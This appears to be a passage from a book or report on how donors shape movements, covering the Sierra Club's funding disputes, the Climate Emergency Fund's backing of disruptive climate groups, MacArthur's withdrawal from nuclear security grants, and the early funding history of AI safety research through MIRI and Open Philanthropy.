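The Club's position after the money shrank is better evidence. Gelbaum gave another $47.7 million between 2005 and 2009, then told the Club and other charities that he would have to give much less. His investments in alternative energy had become hard to sell, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Future of Capitalism (2009), so the cut was unrelated to immigration. The Sierra Club's *Population Control and Immigration* relates that the board endorsed a path to citizenship for immigrants in 2013. If Gelbaum had been all that kept the Club from favouring limits on immigration, it should have moved back toward them by then.

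On balance, Gelbaum rewarded a position that most voting members shared. He may have hastened the change in 1996, and his warning was still a constraint. If the members had voted the other way in 1998, they would have cost the Club $101.5 million without knowing it.

People can easily infer a motive from where money comes from. Future of Capitalism complained that the Club supported energy policies that would make Gelbaum richer. He did invest in clean energy, but the Club had plenty of other reasons to support it.

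### What members and chapters could do

The ballot and the chapters protected the Club in different ways. Members could vote on immigration but never voted on gas, and a vote might not have helped those living near the wells, who by Pope's estimate were only a fifth of the membership. Those members could act through their chapters, which could pass their own resolutions, testify at state hearings and send delegates to the national board, all before most members elsewhere had heard of fracking. Little, the West Virginia chapter board member who asked Brune about the money in 2012, had criticised the national position in the press in 2009.

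A group funded by grants can also listen to people who live near the wells, but those people have no seat on its board and no vote to withdraw. The Club's advantage shouldn't be exaggerated, though, because Dow Jones found that local opposition was already pushing the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had no chapters like the Club's, toward stricter regulation of drilling in 2009.

An election also helped expose a hidden donor. Lamm and his allies lost badly, but their demand to know who had given the money set off a public dispute. A Club official then let slip a remark about a pair of brothers, which helped Weiss identify Gelbaum. The anonymous gas money began three years later, so the Club's leaders evidently hadn't concluded that they should tell members about such gifts. Without that information, members couldn't use their votes to object to the gifts.

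Dues also gave the Club some independence. The gas money came to about $11 a year for each of the 616,000 paid members it had in 2011. A group with that many contributors has at least some chance of replacing a tainted gift, while one funded by three foundation grants would have to find another foundation. Giving up the gas money was still painful. Bruce Hamilton, the Club's deputy executive director, called the gifts "such a large portion" of its financial backing, and the Club turned to a single billionaire within a year of giving them up.

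Open membership has its own danger, because people can join an organisation to try to take it over. In 2004 the Club's leaders said that racist and anti-immigrant websites were urging visitors to vote for Lamm's side. The Los Angeles Times' *Election Becomes a Fight Over Sierra Club's Future* described an alliance of immigration opponents and animal-rights activists. If turnout had been 15%, as it was in 1998, a fairly small organised group could have had a large effect. But the warnings drew more than 160,000 members to vote in 2004, and a takeover would have needed over 110,000 votes for each seat.

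## Donors who paid for disruptive climate protest

Michael Bloomberg funded lawyers and a businesslike campaign at the Sierra Club. Some other rich Americans have funded groups whose members block motorways, throw soup at paintings and risk prison. This seems to contradict channeling, because these outside donors fund the radical strand and want it to stay radical.

### The Climate Emergency Fund

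The best-known of these funders is the Climate Emergency Fund, a Californian charity that raises money each year and passes it on to disruptive groups. The film-maker Rory Kennedy and the entrepreneur Trevor Neilson had the idea after a wildfire in 2018. They took it to Aileen Getty, a granddaughter of the oil magnate J. Paul Getty, who gave $600,000 to start the fund in 2019, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review (other accounts say $500,000). By August 2022 Getty had given $1 million, as Buckley reported in *These Groups Want Disruptive Climate Protests. Oil Heirs Are Funding Them*. The film director Adam McKay pledged $4 million that September.

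The Climate Emergency Fund had more than 2,000 donors in 2022, but three gifts made up more than a third of its income that year. Fox News reported that the fund's tax filing lists one gift of over $1.2 million and two of over $500,000. The figures below for 2021 come from the same Fox News report, and those for later years come from the fund's *2023 Annual Report* and *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

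| Year | Contributions (millions) | Grants (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.3 | about $1.3 |
| 2022 | $6.0 | $5.1 |
| 2023 | $4.7 | $3.7 |
| 2024 | $5.5 | $4.3 |
| 2025 | $4.6 | $4.1 |

The 2024 grants were less than a thousandth of the $6 billion that foundations gave to climate work that year, so they barely count as evidence against channeling. A few other exceptions exist, such as the Equation Campaign, to which two members of the Rockefeller family pledged $30 million over ten years for people fighting pipelines and refineries near their homes.

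The fund is a 501(c)(3), so American donors can deduct their gifts. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page says it pays for things like recruitment, training, press support and art supplies, but "not protest itself". Grantees have to be nonviolent and account for everything they spend. The distinction between protest and the work that supports it is less clear than it sounds, because a salaried organiser can recruit hundreds of people to sit in a road. But it lets donors claim the same deduction for a gift that trains climate protesters as for one that funds a think tank's report.

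According to its *Apply for a Grant* page, the fund supports only groups that use disruption or directly help groups that do. A grantee that became more moderate could therefore lose its money, the reverse of the usual channeling toward moderation. There is little sign, however, that the fund gives grantees orders. Margaret Klein Salamon, its director until 2026, said it generally did not advise them on strategy, and it had no warning before Just Stop Oil threw soup at van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in October 2022.

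The fund itself seems to have become more radical. Its founders had been interested in all kinds of activism, including activism by worried mothers. Getty and another founder, Sarah Ezzy, left the board in 2023, and Getty told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the focus on certain kinds of activism "just didn't align with my values". The board's president that year was Rose Abramoff, a climate scientist and activist from a group the fund had financed, whom police had arrested seven times at protests. The Ford Foundation, by contrast, had tried to make its militant grantees more like itself.

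### Large grants and small gifts

Extinction Rebellion began in Britain in 2018, before the Climate Emergency Fund existed, and its success helped persuade the fund's founders to pay for protest. Extinction Rebellion's finance coordinator told BBC News, for *'I gave up a six-figure salary to join Extinction Rebellion'*, that the group had raised more than £2.5 million in 2019 by October. Gifts of £5,000 or more brought in £1.2 million between March and September, including £300,000 from the band Radiohead, and an online appeal raised another £1 million from smaller donors. The fund had given over £320,000 in six months, according to HuffPost UK's *How Extinction Rebellion Is Funded*. That is about an eighth of the £2.5 million, although the periods don't match exactly.

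The small donors gave quickly when the group was in trouble. After police raided a building where it kept equipment, one email raised £100,000 in 12 hours.

Large donors were less reliable. XR Global Support, a separate body that supports Extinction Rebellion groups around the world, gives its income for five years in its *Financial Year 2023 Update*. Money from major donors and grants fell from £611,856 in 2019 to £95,240 in 2020, while crowdfunding rose by half, to £249,863. Crowdfunding declined later, and by 2023 total income was £165,521, about a fifth of its 2019 level. The Climate Emergency Fund provided 15% of the 2022 income and nothing in 2023. Income recovered to £221,521 in 2025, but the major donors XR Global Support lists for that year are Extinction Rebellion's own Dutch, British and American branches.

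Just Stop Oil depended far more on the fund. It launched in February 2022 to stop the British government licensing new oil and gas projects, using the fund's money for recruitment and training. By August it had received close to $1 million, which helped to pay 40 organisers and activists. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that the fund supplied roughly 90% of its income in the first year and 50% in the second. On the concentration index, a 90% share is equivalent to having at most 1.2 equal funders. A 50% share could be equivalent to as many as four if the rest came from many small donors.

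Small donations eventually became the group's main source of money. In April 2023 a spokesperson told Woody, for *Meet the Money Behind Disruptive Climate Protests*, that the group was raising small donations to diversify its finances. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page later described it as "largely backed by small donations from the public". The page credits the early money to the fund and to McKay, but these sources were not fully independent, because McKay was also one of the fund's largest donors.

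Extinction Rebellion predated the fund and would have existed without it. The fund more plausibly helped create Just Stop Oil, although the activists came from an existing movement. The fund also supported Insulate Britain, which had blocked roads the autumn before Just Stop Oil began.

### Money, law or strategy

Just Stop Oil grew very quickly. Gayle reported in *Just Stop Oil's 'spring uprising' protests funded by US philanthropists* that, by the group's own count, police arrested about 400 of its supporters more than 1,000 times in less than a month. But blockading oil terminals got little press coverage, and the group turned to sports events, galleries and busy roads. One activist who tied himself to a goalpost during a football match said that spectators kicked him and that he later received many death threats. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called the group "eco-zealots", and Labour leader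 Keir Starmer called its activists "arrogant".

In January 2023 Extinction Rebellion announced a temporary end to disruption so that it could build a broader coalition, and that April thousands of people gathered peacefully around Parliament. In the same week a Just Stop Oil supporter threw orange powder over a snooker table at the world championship. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Case Statement April 2026* compares online interest in the two events to argue that disruption is often the only way to get attention. The fund would presumably have preferred Extinction Rebellion to continue its disruption, but the group was funded mostly by individual gifts and so was free to choose differently.

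In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its disruptive actions in April. Lack of money is the weakest explanation for this decision. The energy entrepreneur Dale Vince, who had given the group £340,000, stopped funding it in October 2023 because he thought more protest would help the Conservatives, according to BBC News' *Dale Vince*. But the group continued for another year and a half. By then it relied mainly on small donors, and the Climate Emergency Fund was still contributing.

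Just Stop Oil explained its decision by saying it had won. Labour, which came to power in July 2024, had promised to issue no new oil and gas licences. The Climate Emergency Fund claims that each dollar given to the group kept 27.3 tons of carbon dioxide in the ground, which assumes that the protests caused the policy. Labour denied that the group had influenced it. Victory on licences can't fully explain the decision, because Just Stop Oil had already moved on to a larger demand, a treaty to end the extraction and burning of fossil fuels by 2030.

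The law probably mattered most, because the fund could pay for organisers but couldn't supply people willing to spend years in prison. A 2022 act set a maximum sentence of ten years for causing a public nuisance. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, a co-founder of both groups, to five years for planning to block the M25, the motorway around London, and four others to four years each. The Court of Appeal shortened the sentences in March 2025, but they were still severe for nonviolent protest. Just Stop Oil's *Making changes to your monthly donation* told supporters that people awaiting sentence could face a combined 100 years in prison.

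Extinction Rebellion's Dutch branch is a useful comparison because it had the same funder and used similar tactics. In 2023 it blocked a motorway into The Hague for 27 days. Police made more than 9,000 arrests but soon released most of the protesters, and people kept coming back until parliament asked for a plan to phase out fossil fuel subsidies. In Australia, courts struck down anti-protest laws used against Rising Tide, another grantee, and thousands joined its blockade of a coal port in 2025. The Climate Emergency Fund chose these cases for its annual reports because they went well, so they are not a fair sample. Still, they suggest that lighter penalties helped disruptive groups keep going.

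Money may explain more of Extinction Rebellion's decline. XR Global Support blamed falling donations partly on the cost of living and partly on competition from other climate groups, some of which the Climate Emergency Fund had helped to start. McCarthy and Zald would have expected this. The British branch now spends about £500,000 a year on basic activities, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *Finance and Fundraising*. That is half of what its October 2019 protests alone cost.

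In 2025 the fund spent about $500,000 more than it received, and its cash fell from $1.5 million to $550,000. Many more of its donors chose to stay anonymous that year, which the fund attributed to growing political hostility. It is now paying experienced organisers to coach new groups, and plans to back protests against data centres that run on fossil fuels.

### Whether radicals help moderates

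The fund's *2023 Annual Report* argues that a disruptive flank makes every other part of a movement more effective. Haines's figures on civil rights donations were consistent with this but could not show why donors gave. Experiments can isolate the effect of a radical group, but they are somewhat less realistic.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and another group whose aims and tactics varied. When the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. Radical aims did not have this effect. This matters for groups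 like PauseAI, which makes a radical demand, a halt to building the most powerful AI, but protests lawfully.

People in these experiments read short descriptions and answered straight away. Outside the laboratory, people hear about the radicals for months, often from hostile newspapers and politicians, and may not know that the moderates exist. Saying that you support a group takes no money or effort, so we can't infer from the results whether anyone would join it or donate to it.

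In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, Ostarek and colleagues (2024) tested the idea during a real campaign. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25 in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from about 50% to about 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

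The study had no comparison group of people who missed the protest, and that year's United Nations climate summit began in the same week. People who followed the news more closely would have heard more about both, so the summit could account for some of the change. An earlier survey study, *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss of public support for climate policies*, did not compare people by how much they had heard about Just Stop Oil, because its researchers thought those who had heard most would already care about the climate and so be easier to persuade. Ostarek and colleagues compared each person's answers with their earlier ones, which accounts for differences in people's initial views but not in how easily they change their minds.

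Buckley cites a less encouraging study from the universities of Toronto and Stanford, which found that disruptive protests attract publicity but can damage a movement's credibility and put off potential supporters. Feinberg and Willer worked on that study too, and its findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because a protest can make people dislike the group responsible and still make more moderate groups look reasonable.

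### A donor who wants the moderates to win

Three per cent of British adults is about 1.5 million people, and the fund had given Just Stop Oil roughly $1 million by that summer. If the protest caused the whole increase, each new supporter of Friends of the Earth cost less than a dollar, far less than most advertising would cost per supporter. But these supporters only gave a more favourable answer in a survey, and the increase may not have lasted.

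The calculation also attributes the whole campaign to the donor. Once a radical group has other income, one more grant may change very little, and a donor who prefers the moderates can let others fund the radicals and still benefit from the contrast. The case for funding radicals is strongest in a group's first year, when it might not survive without the money, but that is also when a donor knows least about what the group will do.

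A donor who funds both strands can make them look like one. Vince's company had given Labour more than £1.4 million, and Conservatives demanded that the party return his donations because he also funded Just Stop Oil. Sunak claimed that the group was "writing Keir Starmer's energy policy". The contrast in the experiments depends on people seeing two separate groups, and a shared donor gives opponents a reason to say they are not. Anonymous giving avoids this only until someone finds out, as happened with the Sierra Club's money from the gas industry. A donor who mainly wants the moderates to win should probably give to them, unless the radical group would collapse without help.

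## The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security

In February 2021 the MacArthur Foundation emailed its nuclear security grantees to say it would wind down the programme. It had made grants in the field since the 1980s and was its largest private funder. MacArthur still had plenty of money, and it published much of its reasoning, along with two evaluations it had commissioned.

### Four strands and a few foundations

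Private work on nuclear weapons has roughly four strands. Arms controllers seek agreements that limit weapons, such as New START, which capped the American and Russian arsenals until it expired in February 2026. Disarmament groups want to abolish the weapons. Specialists in nuclear materials try to secure or eliminate highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the essential ingredients of a bomb. Deterrence scholars study whether the threat of retaliation prevents attacks. Many think tanks do several of these things at once, so their budgets are hard to divide between strands.

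GiveWell's *Nuclear Security*, which reviewed the field before MacArthur's exit, put giving by major American foundations at about $30 million a year. Most of it supported policy research and graduate education. Some paid for advocacy and for "track II" meetings, where analysts talk unofficially with current and former officials from other countries.

The number of funders had been falling for decades. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984 and 25 in 1994. Ford and the W. Alton Jones Foundation left the field in the 2000s. *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* (Krepon) names three main long-term backers: MacArthur, the Ploughshares Fund and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which is separate from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

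### The bet on nuclear materials

Julia Stasch, who became MacArthur's president in 2014, inherited 18 programmes and replaced many of them with a few large, time-limited "Big Bets". The nuclear bet was to end the production of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium worldwide and eliminate the stockpiles. MacArthur hoped for a stable system of treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the materials by 2030. It made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020, according to *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), the first of the two evaluations.

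Summits under President Obama had led many countries to reduce or give up their nuclear material. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, MacArthur put more money into defending existing agreements, but the United States then left several of them, including the nuclear deal with Iran. The evaluators credited grantees with contributing to modest successes, such as the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina, and with keeping unofficial talks going. But they saw no "clear line of sight" to the goals for 2025 and 2030, partly because private groups could do little without support from national leaders.

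They added that this could change if politics improved and MacArthur revised its strategy. *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, published by the foundation, reports that MacArthur instead decided at the end of 2020 to stop making nuclear grants. MacArthur had based its timetable on the assumption that a president friendly to arms control, if elected in 2020, would need a full term to stabilise the system. Joe Biden, who wanted to extend New START, had just won that election.

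MacArthur has described the exit as the end of a time-limited programme, but a footnote in its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) says that the programme ended "earlier than originally planned". John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told Inside Philanthropy that he hadn't expected the exit and doubted that anyone he knew in the field had. The same article, *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, suggests another motive. John Palfrey had replaced Stasch in 2019, and all four Big Bets from Stasch's time were due to end by 2026. Palfrey said that a foundation has to end programmes to "change with the times" and support a more diverse set of grantees. The evaluation gave MacArthur a reason to leave, but a new president might have wanted to make room for other work anyway.

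### What the closing grants bought

Grantees had nearly three years' notice of the exit. MacArthur made its last grant decisions in June 2022, ended its funding in 2023 and closed the programme in 2024. It spent about $30 million on this final phase, including roughly $4 million outside the four main purposes below.

| Purpose | Grantees | Amount (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible support for established organisations | 10 | $12.8 |
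| Bringing new people and groups into the field | 13 | $5.5 |
| Research that challenges deterrence theory | 5 | $4.3 |
| Security risks of expanding nuclear power | 5 | $3.1 |

Eliminating nuclear materials, the main goal since 2015, was no longer a goal in its own right. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater explain in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that MacArthur now put less emphasis on particular policy outcomes and more on strengthening the field. The established organisations included the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Carnegie Endowment and a Harvard research project. They could spend the money as they liked, and one grantee used it to obtain matching funds from an individual donor.

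The evaluators reported that two years was too short for the shorter-term projects to produce much rigorous research, and that deterrence theory had not fundamentally changed. MacArthur was also paying to recruit people into the field while withdrawing much of the money that might have employed them. Some grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

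### How much money the field lost

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) puts private giving at about $47 million a year, including about $15 million (32%) from MacArthur. MacArthur's own total of $100.8 million averages nearly $18 million a year, which would be 38%. *Consolidation and Redesign*, an announcement by the disarmament group Global Zero, says MacArthur provided more than half of the field's resources.

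These estimates may differ mainly because the total varied so much from year to year. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a prediction market, quotes annual totals from a database of peace and security grants. The totals rose from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then fell to $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. MacArthur's typical annual funding of $15 million would be 18% of the 2018 total, 45% of the 2020 total and 55% of the 2021 total. On the concentration index, a 32% share means the field had the equivalent of at most ten equal funders, and a 45% share at most five.

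The total had fallen by 60% in the two years before MacArthur announced its exit. Some of that drop may reflect how foundations report grants, because the database relies on their submissions and a large multi-year grant can inflate a single year. But the field was probably already shrinking. Subtracting $15 million from Toma's average of $47 million leaves $32 million, a loss of about a third. Toma expected new donors to reduce the gap to about $5 million a year after 2023.

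### Who merged, who managed and who had few alternatives

The clearest organisational change was the merger of Global Zero with Beyond the Bomb, another campaign group. The two groups began planning it in 2020, prompted partly by a damning report on the field's working culture and the death of Global Zero's co-founder, Bruce Blair. Global Zero says that MacArthur's exit, which did not start the merger, "only reinforced the need" for a new approach.

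Neither the closing evaluation nor Inside Philanthropy's 2024 article names a group that closed because MacArthur left. Nearly half of the ten established organisations found some replacement money before the grants ended, though most still worried that they could not carry on as before. These ten are not a fair sample, because MacArthur had picked them as the field's anchors and given them flexible money to prepare. Many of the 88 earlier grantees had neither that status nor that money, and interviews with the ten would not show whether small groups shrank or closed.

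The damage is hard to judge from what grantees say. In July 2021, Tierney wrote to the Center's supporters "with considerable urgency" about the loss (Tierney, 2021, *'A big blow'*). By early 2024, he told Inside Philanthropy that the Center was "very stable" and would adjust. He wrote the first statement for potential donors and made the second after the Center had had three years to prepare. In the same 2024 article, Rachel Bronson of the Bulletin still called the exit disruptive.

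Groups with few other backers had the most to lose from MacArthur's exit. Toma mapped the grants and found that MacArthur supported some organisations with few other major funders. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* adds that MacArthur's money had reached some grassroots projects as well as universities and policy centres. Global Zero complains that expert-centred work had always won most of the funding, so grassroots groups may have lost less money than the think tanks but had fewer places to apply for more.

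### Longview and the Carnegie consortium

The main newcomer was Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. In 2022 Longview expected to give about $10 million a year to nuclear work, according to Toma. It made that forecast before FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed that November. Open Philanthropy, a much larger grant adviser linked to the same movement, contributed $500,000 over two years, according to its *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking*.

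Longview Philanthropy brought in new donors but hired an experienced grantmaker, Carl Robichaud, who had run Carnegie's nuclear grants until August 2021. When it announced the programme, Longview said it valued its first grantee, the Council on Strategic Risks, partly for its strong networks among American and international security officials and experts. The older foundations had also liked this kind of insider work.

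In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York organised a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) gives the launch budget as up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years. If the whole budget is spread over two years, it comes to about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give. Members other than Carnegie would provide only about $3 million of that each year, and some of them were already funding nuclear work.

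Nearly 500 applicants responded to the first call for proposals, and 12 won grants. Their awards, listed in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026), total $5.44 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* values the promising proposals at over $68 million, so the awards covered about 8% of that amount. Applicants may ask for more than they need, but the gap is still very large.

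The consortium also broadened the field's funding less than its list of members suggests. A separate announcement, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), shows that Carnegie paid almost $3 million of the $5.44 million, or 55%. Carnegie is now the field's largest private funder, so the field depends on another old foundation in place of MacArthur.

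The new funders have different priorities. Longview's fund concentrates on how AI, space weapons and missile defence affect deterrence, and on what arms control could look like without New START. Three of the consortium's 12 projects, with a quarter of the money, concern nuclear weapons or escalation in space. Only one, a $473,500 project to estimate China's nuclear programme, is mainly about stocks of nuclear material, and none funds a grassroots disarmament campaign. The materials strand, once the largest funder's main concern, is a minor one for its successors. But its political prospects had worsened before MacArthur left, as talks on a treaty to stop producing the materials had already stalled.

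The need for outside expertise may meanwhile have grown. The Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* argued in 2025 that layoffs and a proposed reorganisation at the State Department would weaken the government's own capacity. In 2026 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, joined the consortium, which held a second call for proposals that May. Applicants could request up to $1 million, with decisions likely in late autumn or winter, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks*.

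### Giving up a goal and leaving a field

There is a reasonable case for MacArthur's decision. Money kept in one field out of habit can't go to another where it might do more good. Toma regretted the exit but criticised funders who keep favourite groups on "philanthropic life-support" out of ego or inertia, and thought some groups should merge or close. Persbo and Seyle, who work for PAX sapiens, say that nuclear groups failed to adapt as donors' expectations changed. They also quote a MacArthur vice president who said many analysts doubted that private funding had made much difference to the end of the Cold War.

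Krepon gives a good counterexample. As the Soviet Union was breaking up, experts at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution worked out how to deal with its poorly secured nuclear weapons when nobody else had a plan. If private expertise matters mostly in rare moments like that one, visible progress over five years is a poor measure of its value. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association made a similar point to Inside Philanthropy, noting that people have been trying to stop the production of these materials since the 1960s.

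MacArthur had strong evidence that it would miss its 2030 target. That was a good reason to drop the target but a weaker reason to stop funding the whole field, since the foundation's evaluators had found some value in work that only slowed the decline of existing agreements. A funder can also drop a line of work and stay in the cause area. Good Ventures, the main foundation funding Open Philanthropy's grants, later did this in AI safety and animal welfare.

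The harm done by an exit also depends on which funders remain. MacArthur's climate bet, which was due to end in 2026, had paid out $458.7 million in less than a decade, or very roughly $50 million a year. That is far more than it gave to nuclear work, but less than 1% of the $6 billion that foundations gave to climate work in 2024. MacArthur could leave both fields with equal care and still do much more harm in nuclear security, because that field is smaller. Toma feared a "potentially irreversible" loss of experts, and funding that resumes ten years later may not bring them back.

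MacArthur has since partly returned to the wider field. It announced a peace programme in 2026, and Palfrey, in *Reimagining Peace*, promises longer-term general support instead of a focus on single issues. MacArthur's job notice from that July, *Director, Peace Program* (2026), offers an initial term of five years and mentions nuclear security only as part of the foundation's past work.

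## AI safety's early funders, the rise of Open Philanthropy and the collapse of FTX

In November 2022 a large group of AI safety projects lost their funder in a week, whereas MacArthur's nuclear grantees had nearly three years to prepare for its exit. AI safety was then about twenty years old as a field, and for most of that time it had relied on a few people who had made fortunes in technology.

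### A small institute and its donors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For several years it mainly wrote about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. The investor Peter Thiel was an important early donor. According to the Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* page, he offered $100,000 in 2006 to match other donations, and half of a $400,000 matching fund the next year.

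The institute was still tiny in 2011, when Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff. It spent about $500,000 a year and, by its own rough estimate, had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel gave $250,000 of that, or 36% to 50%. The institute had no immediate plans for using more money, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had recently become a donor, told GiveWell (2011) that it seemed to have enough for what it was doing.

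Small givers probably provided much of the rest. MIRI's *Top Contributors* page counts 4,813 contributors up to April 2026 and names fewer than 200 who gave $5,000 or more. Thiel's foundation and Tallinn each gave about $1.6 million directly. Vitalik Buterin, inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $5.4 million, and Open Philanthropy gave $15.9 million.

The last of these totals is surprising, because Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, had been one of the institute's most persistent critics. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors to do good. In a 2012 post, he argued that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than giving it. The institute wanted to find a way to give a superintelligent machine goals that were safe for humanity. Karnofsky thought that even if a hundred brilliant people had checked a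 proof that its goals were safe, switching on such a machine would have a more than 90% chance of going badly, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought the institute had neglected a safer design, a "tool" that would recommend actions without carrying them out, as Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, accepted many of the complaints, especially those about how it had been run. In 2013 the institute took its present name and turned to technical research. Karnofsky's criticism may have contributed to this change, but the staff had told him in 2011 that they were already trying to publish in academic journals and hoped to build a research team.

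### Theory and experiment

MIRI's new programme, agent foundations, used mathematics to study idealised reasoners. One problem was how to estimate how likely a statement is to be true when the answer is already settled but would take too much work to calculate. For example, until somebody calculates the billionth digit of pi, one in ten seems a sensible estimate of the chance that it is a 7. MIRI wanted general rules for making such estimates. Another problem was how a machine could rewrite its own program and still keep the same goal. Supporters of this work thought that nobody could safely build a very powerful machine without first understanding such questions.

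The other strand ran experiments on machine-learning systems, programs that learn from examples. Researchers might test whether a program can learn what people want from their behavior, or whether it can detect a situation unlike anything in its training. They increasingly worked with deep learning, which trains large networks of simple connected units. An experiment can show within weeks that an idea doesn't work, but a method that works on today's systems may fail on the much more capable ones that both strands worry about.

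The division affected who could judge the work and who would hire the people doing it. It wasn't absolute, since a machine-learning researcher can prove theorems and a theorist can write code.

### Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a young volunteer-run nonprofit, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, and afterwards Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute invited proposals for about $6 million of the money, and nearly 300 teams applied.

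Open Philanthropy was then a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, and had named AI risk a priority that March. Its staff read the proposals, decided there were more good ones than Musk's money could cover, and added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the combined sum. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes these as the first set of grants explicitly intended to fund mainstream academic work on the subject. The grants helped build a field, as the foundations' early grants for forest certification had, but universities already employed most of the people the AI funders wanted to reach.

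The 37 winning projects covered both strands and other topics. Grants went to MIRI and to teams studying how machines could learn human preferences and explain their decisions, how AI would affect the economy, and how people could keep control of autonomous weapons. Oxford and Cambridge got a new centre for AI policy. Deep learning was somewhat under-represented, which GiveWell suspected was partly due to the organisers' advice on grant size. They had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong teams from leading institutions then withdrew.

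Musk's money also had to be paid out in equal parts over three years, which made it hard to fund shorter projects. Open Philanthropy's had no such restriction, and Open Philanthropy later estimated that its programme officer had saved some value in about ten projects by reworking their budgets. Open Philanthropy therefore had more influence than one would expect from a funder that supplied a sixth of the money.

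The people involved knew each other well. Muehlhauser had left MIRI to work for GiveWell, and his successor, Nate Soares, shared a house with two of GiveWell's analysts. Paul Christiano, one of the winning researchers, also advised Open Philanthropy. GiveWell disclosed these ties, and avoiding them all would have been difficult in such a small field. But they make it harder to treat the funder's judgement as independent of the field's.

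### The 2016 review

The next year Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI was then spending about $2 million a year, and the grant would have let it hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy's staff first organised an unusually thorough review of five recent results, all from agent foundations. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics read the papers, and one staff member spent about 100 hours on the research agenda. The staff and advisers then discussed it for a day.

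Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. It also criticized MIRI for having little contact with mainstream academia and often communicating undiplomatically.

The four advisers, Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential agenda for the experimental strand, so MIRI's supporters could reasonably object that its rivals had judged its work. But MIRI (2016) described the outside academics' published reviews as generally negative too, and most of the criticisms as reasonable. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI.

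Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway. It was unsure of its own assessment, wanted some researchers to think differently from the rest, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the problem. The staff chose the amount partly to signal that they saw value in MIRI without endorsing its whole budget.

A year later they raised the grant to $3.75 million over three years, mainly because one respected machine-learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's result on "logical induction" very positively. Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited sums against them while risking only a limited amount. Most of the advisers remained sceptical. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* also says that a large grant would no longer look like a special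 endorsement, because it had made several others by then.

Some of those others were much larger. These are the grants to MIRI alongside some of the main ones to machine-learning researchers and policy centres:

| Year | Recipient | Amount (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute's research competition | $1.2 |
| 2016 | MIRI | $0.5 |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 |
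| 2017 | OpenAI, over three years | $30.0 |
| 2017 | MIRI, over three years | $3.8 |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55.0 |
| 2019 | MIRI, over two years | $2.7 |
| 2020 | Fellowships for AI researchers, one year's class | $2.3 |
| 2020 | Centre for the Governance of AI | $0.5 |
| 2020 | MIRI, over two years | $7.7 |

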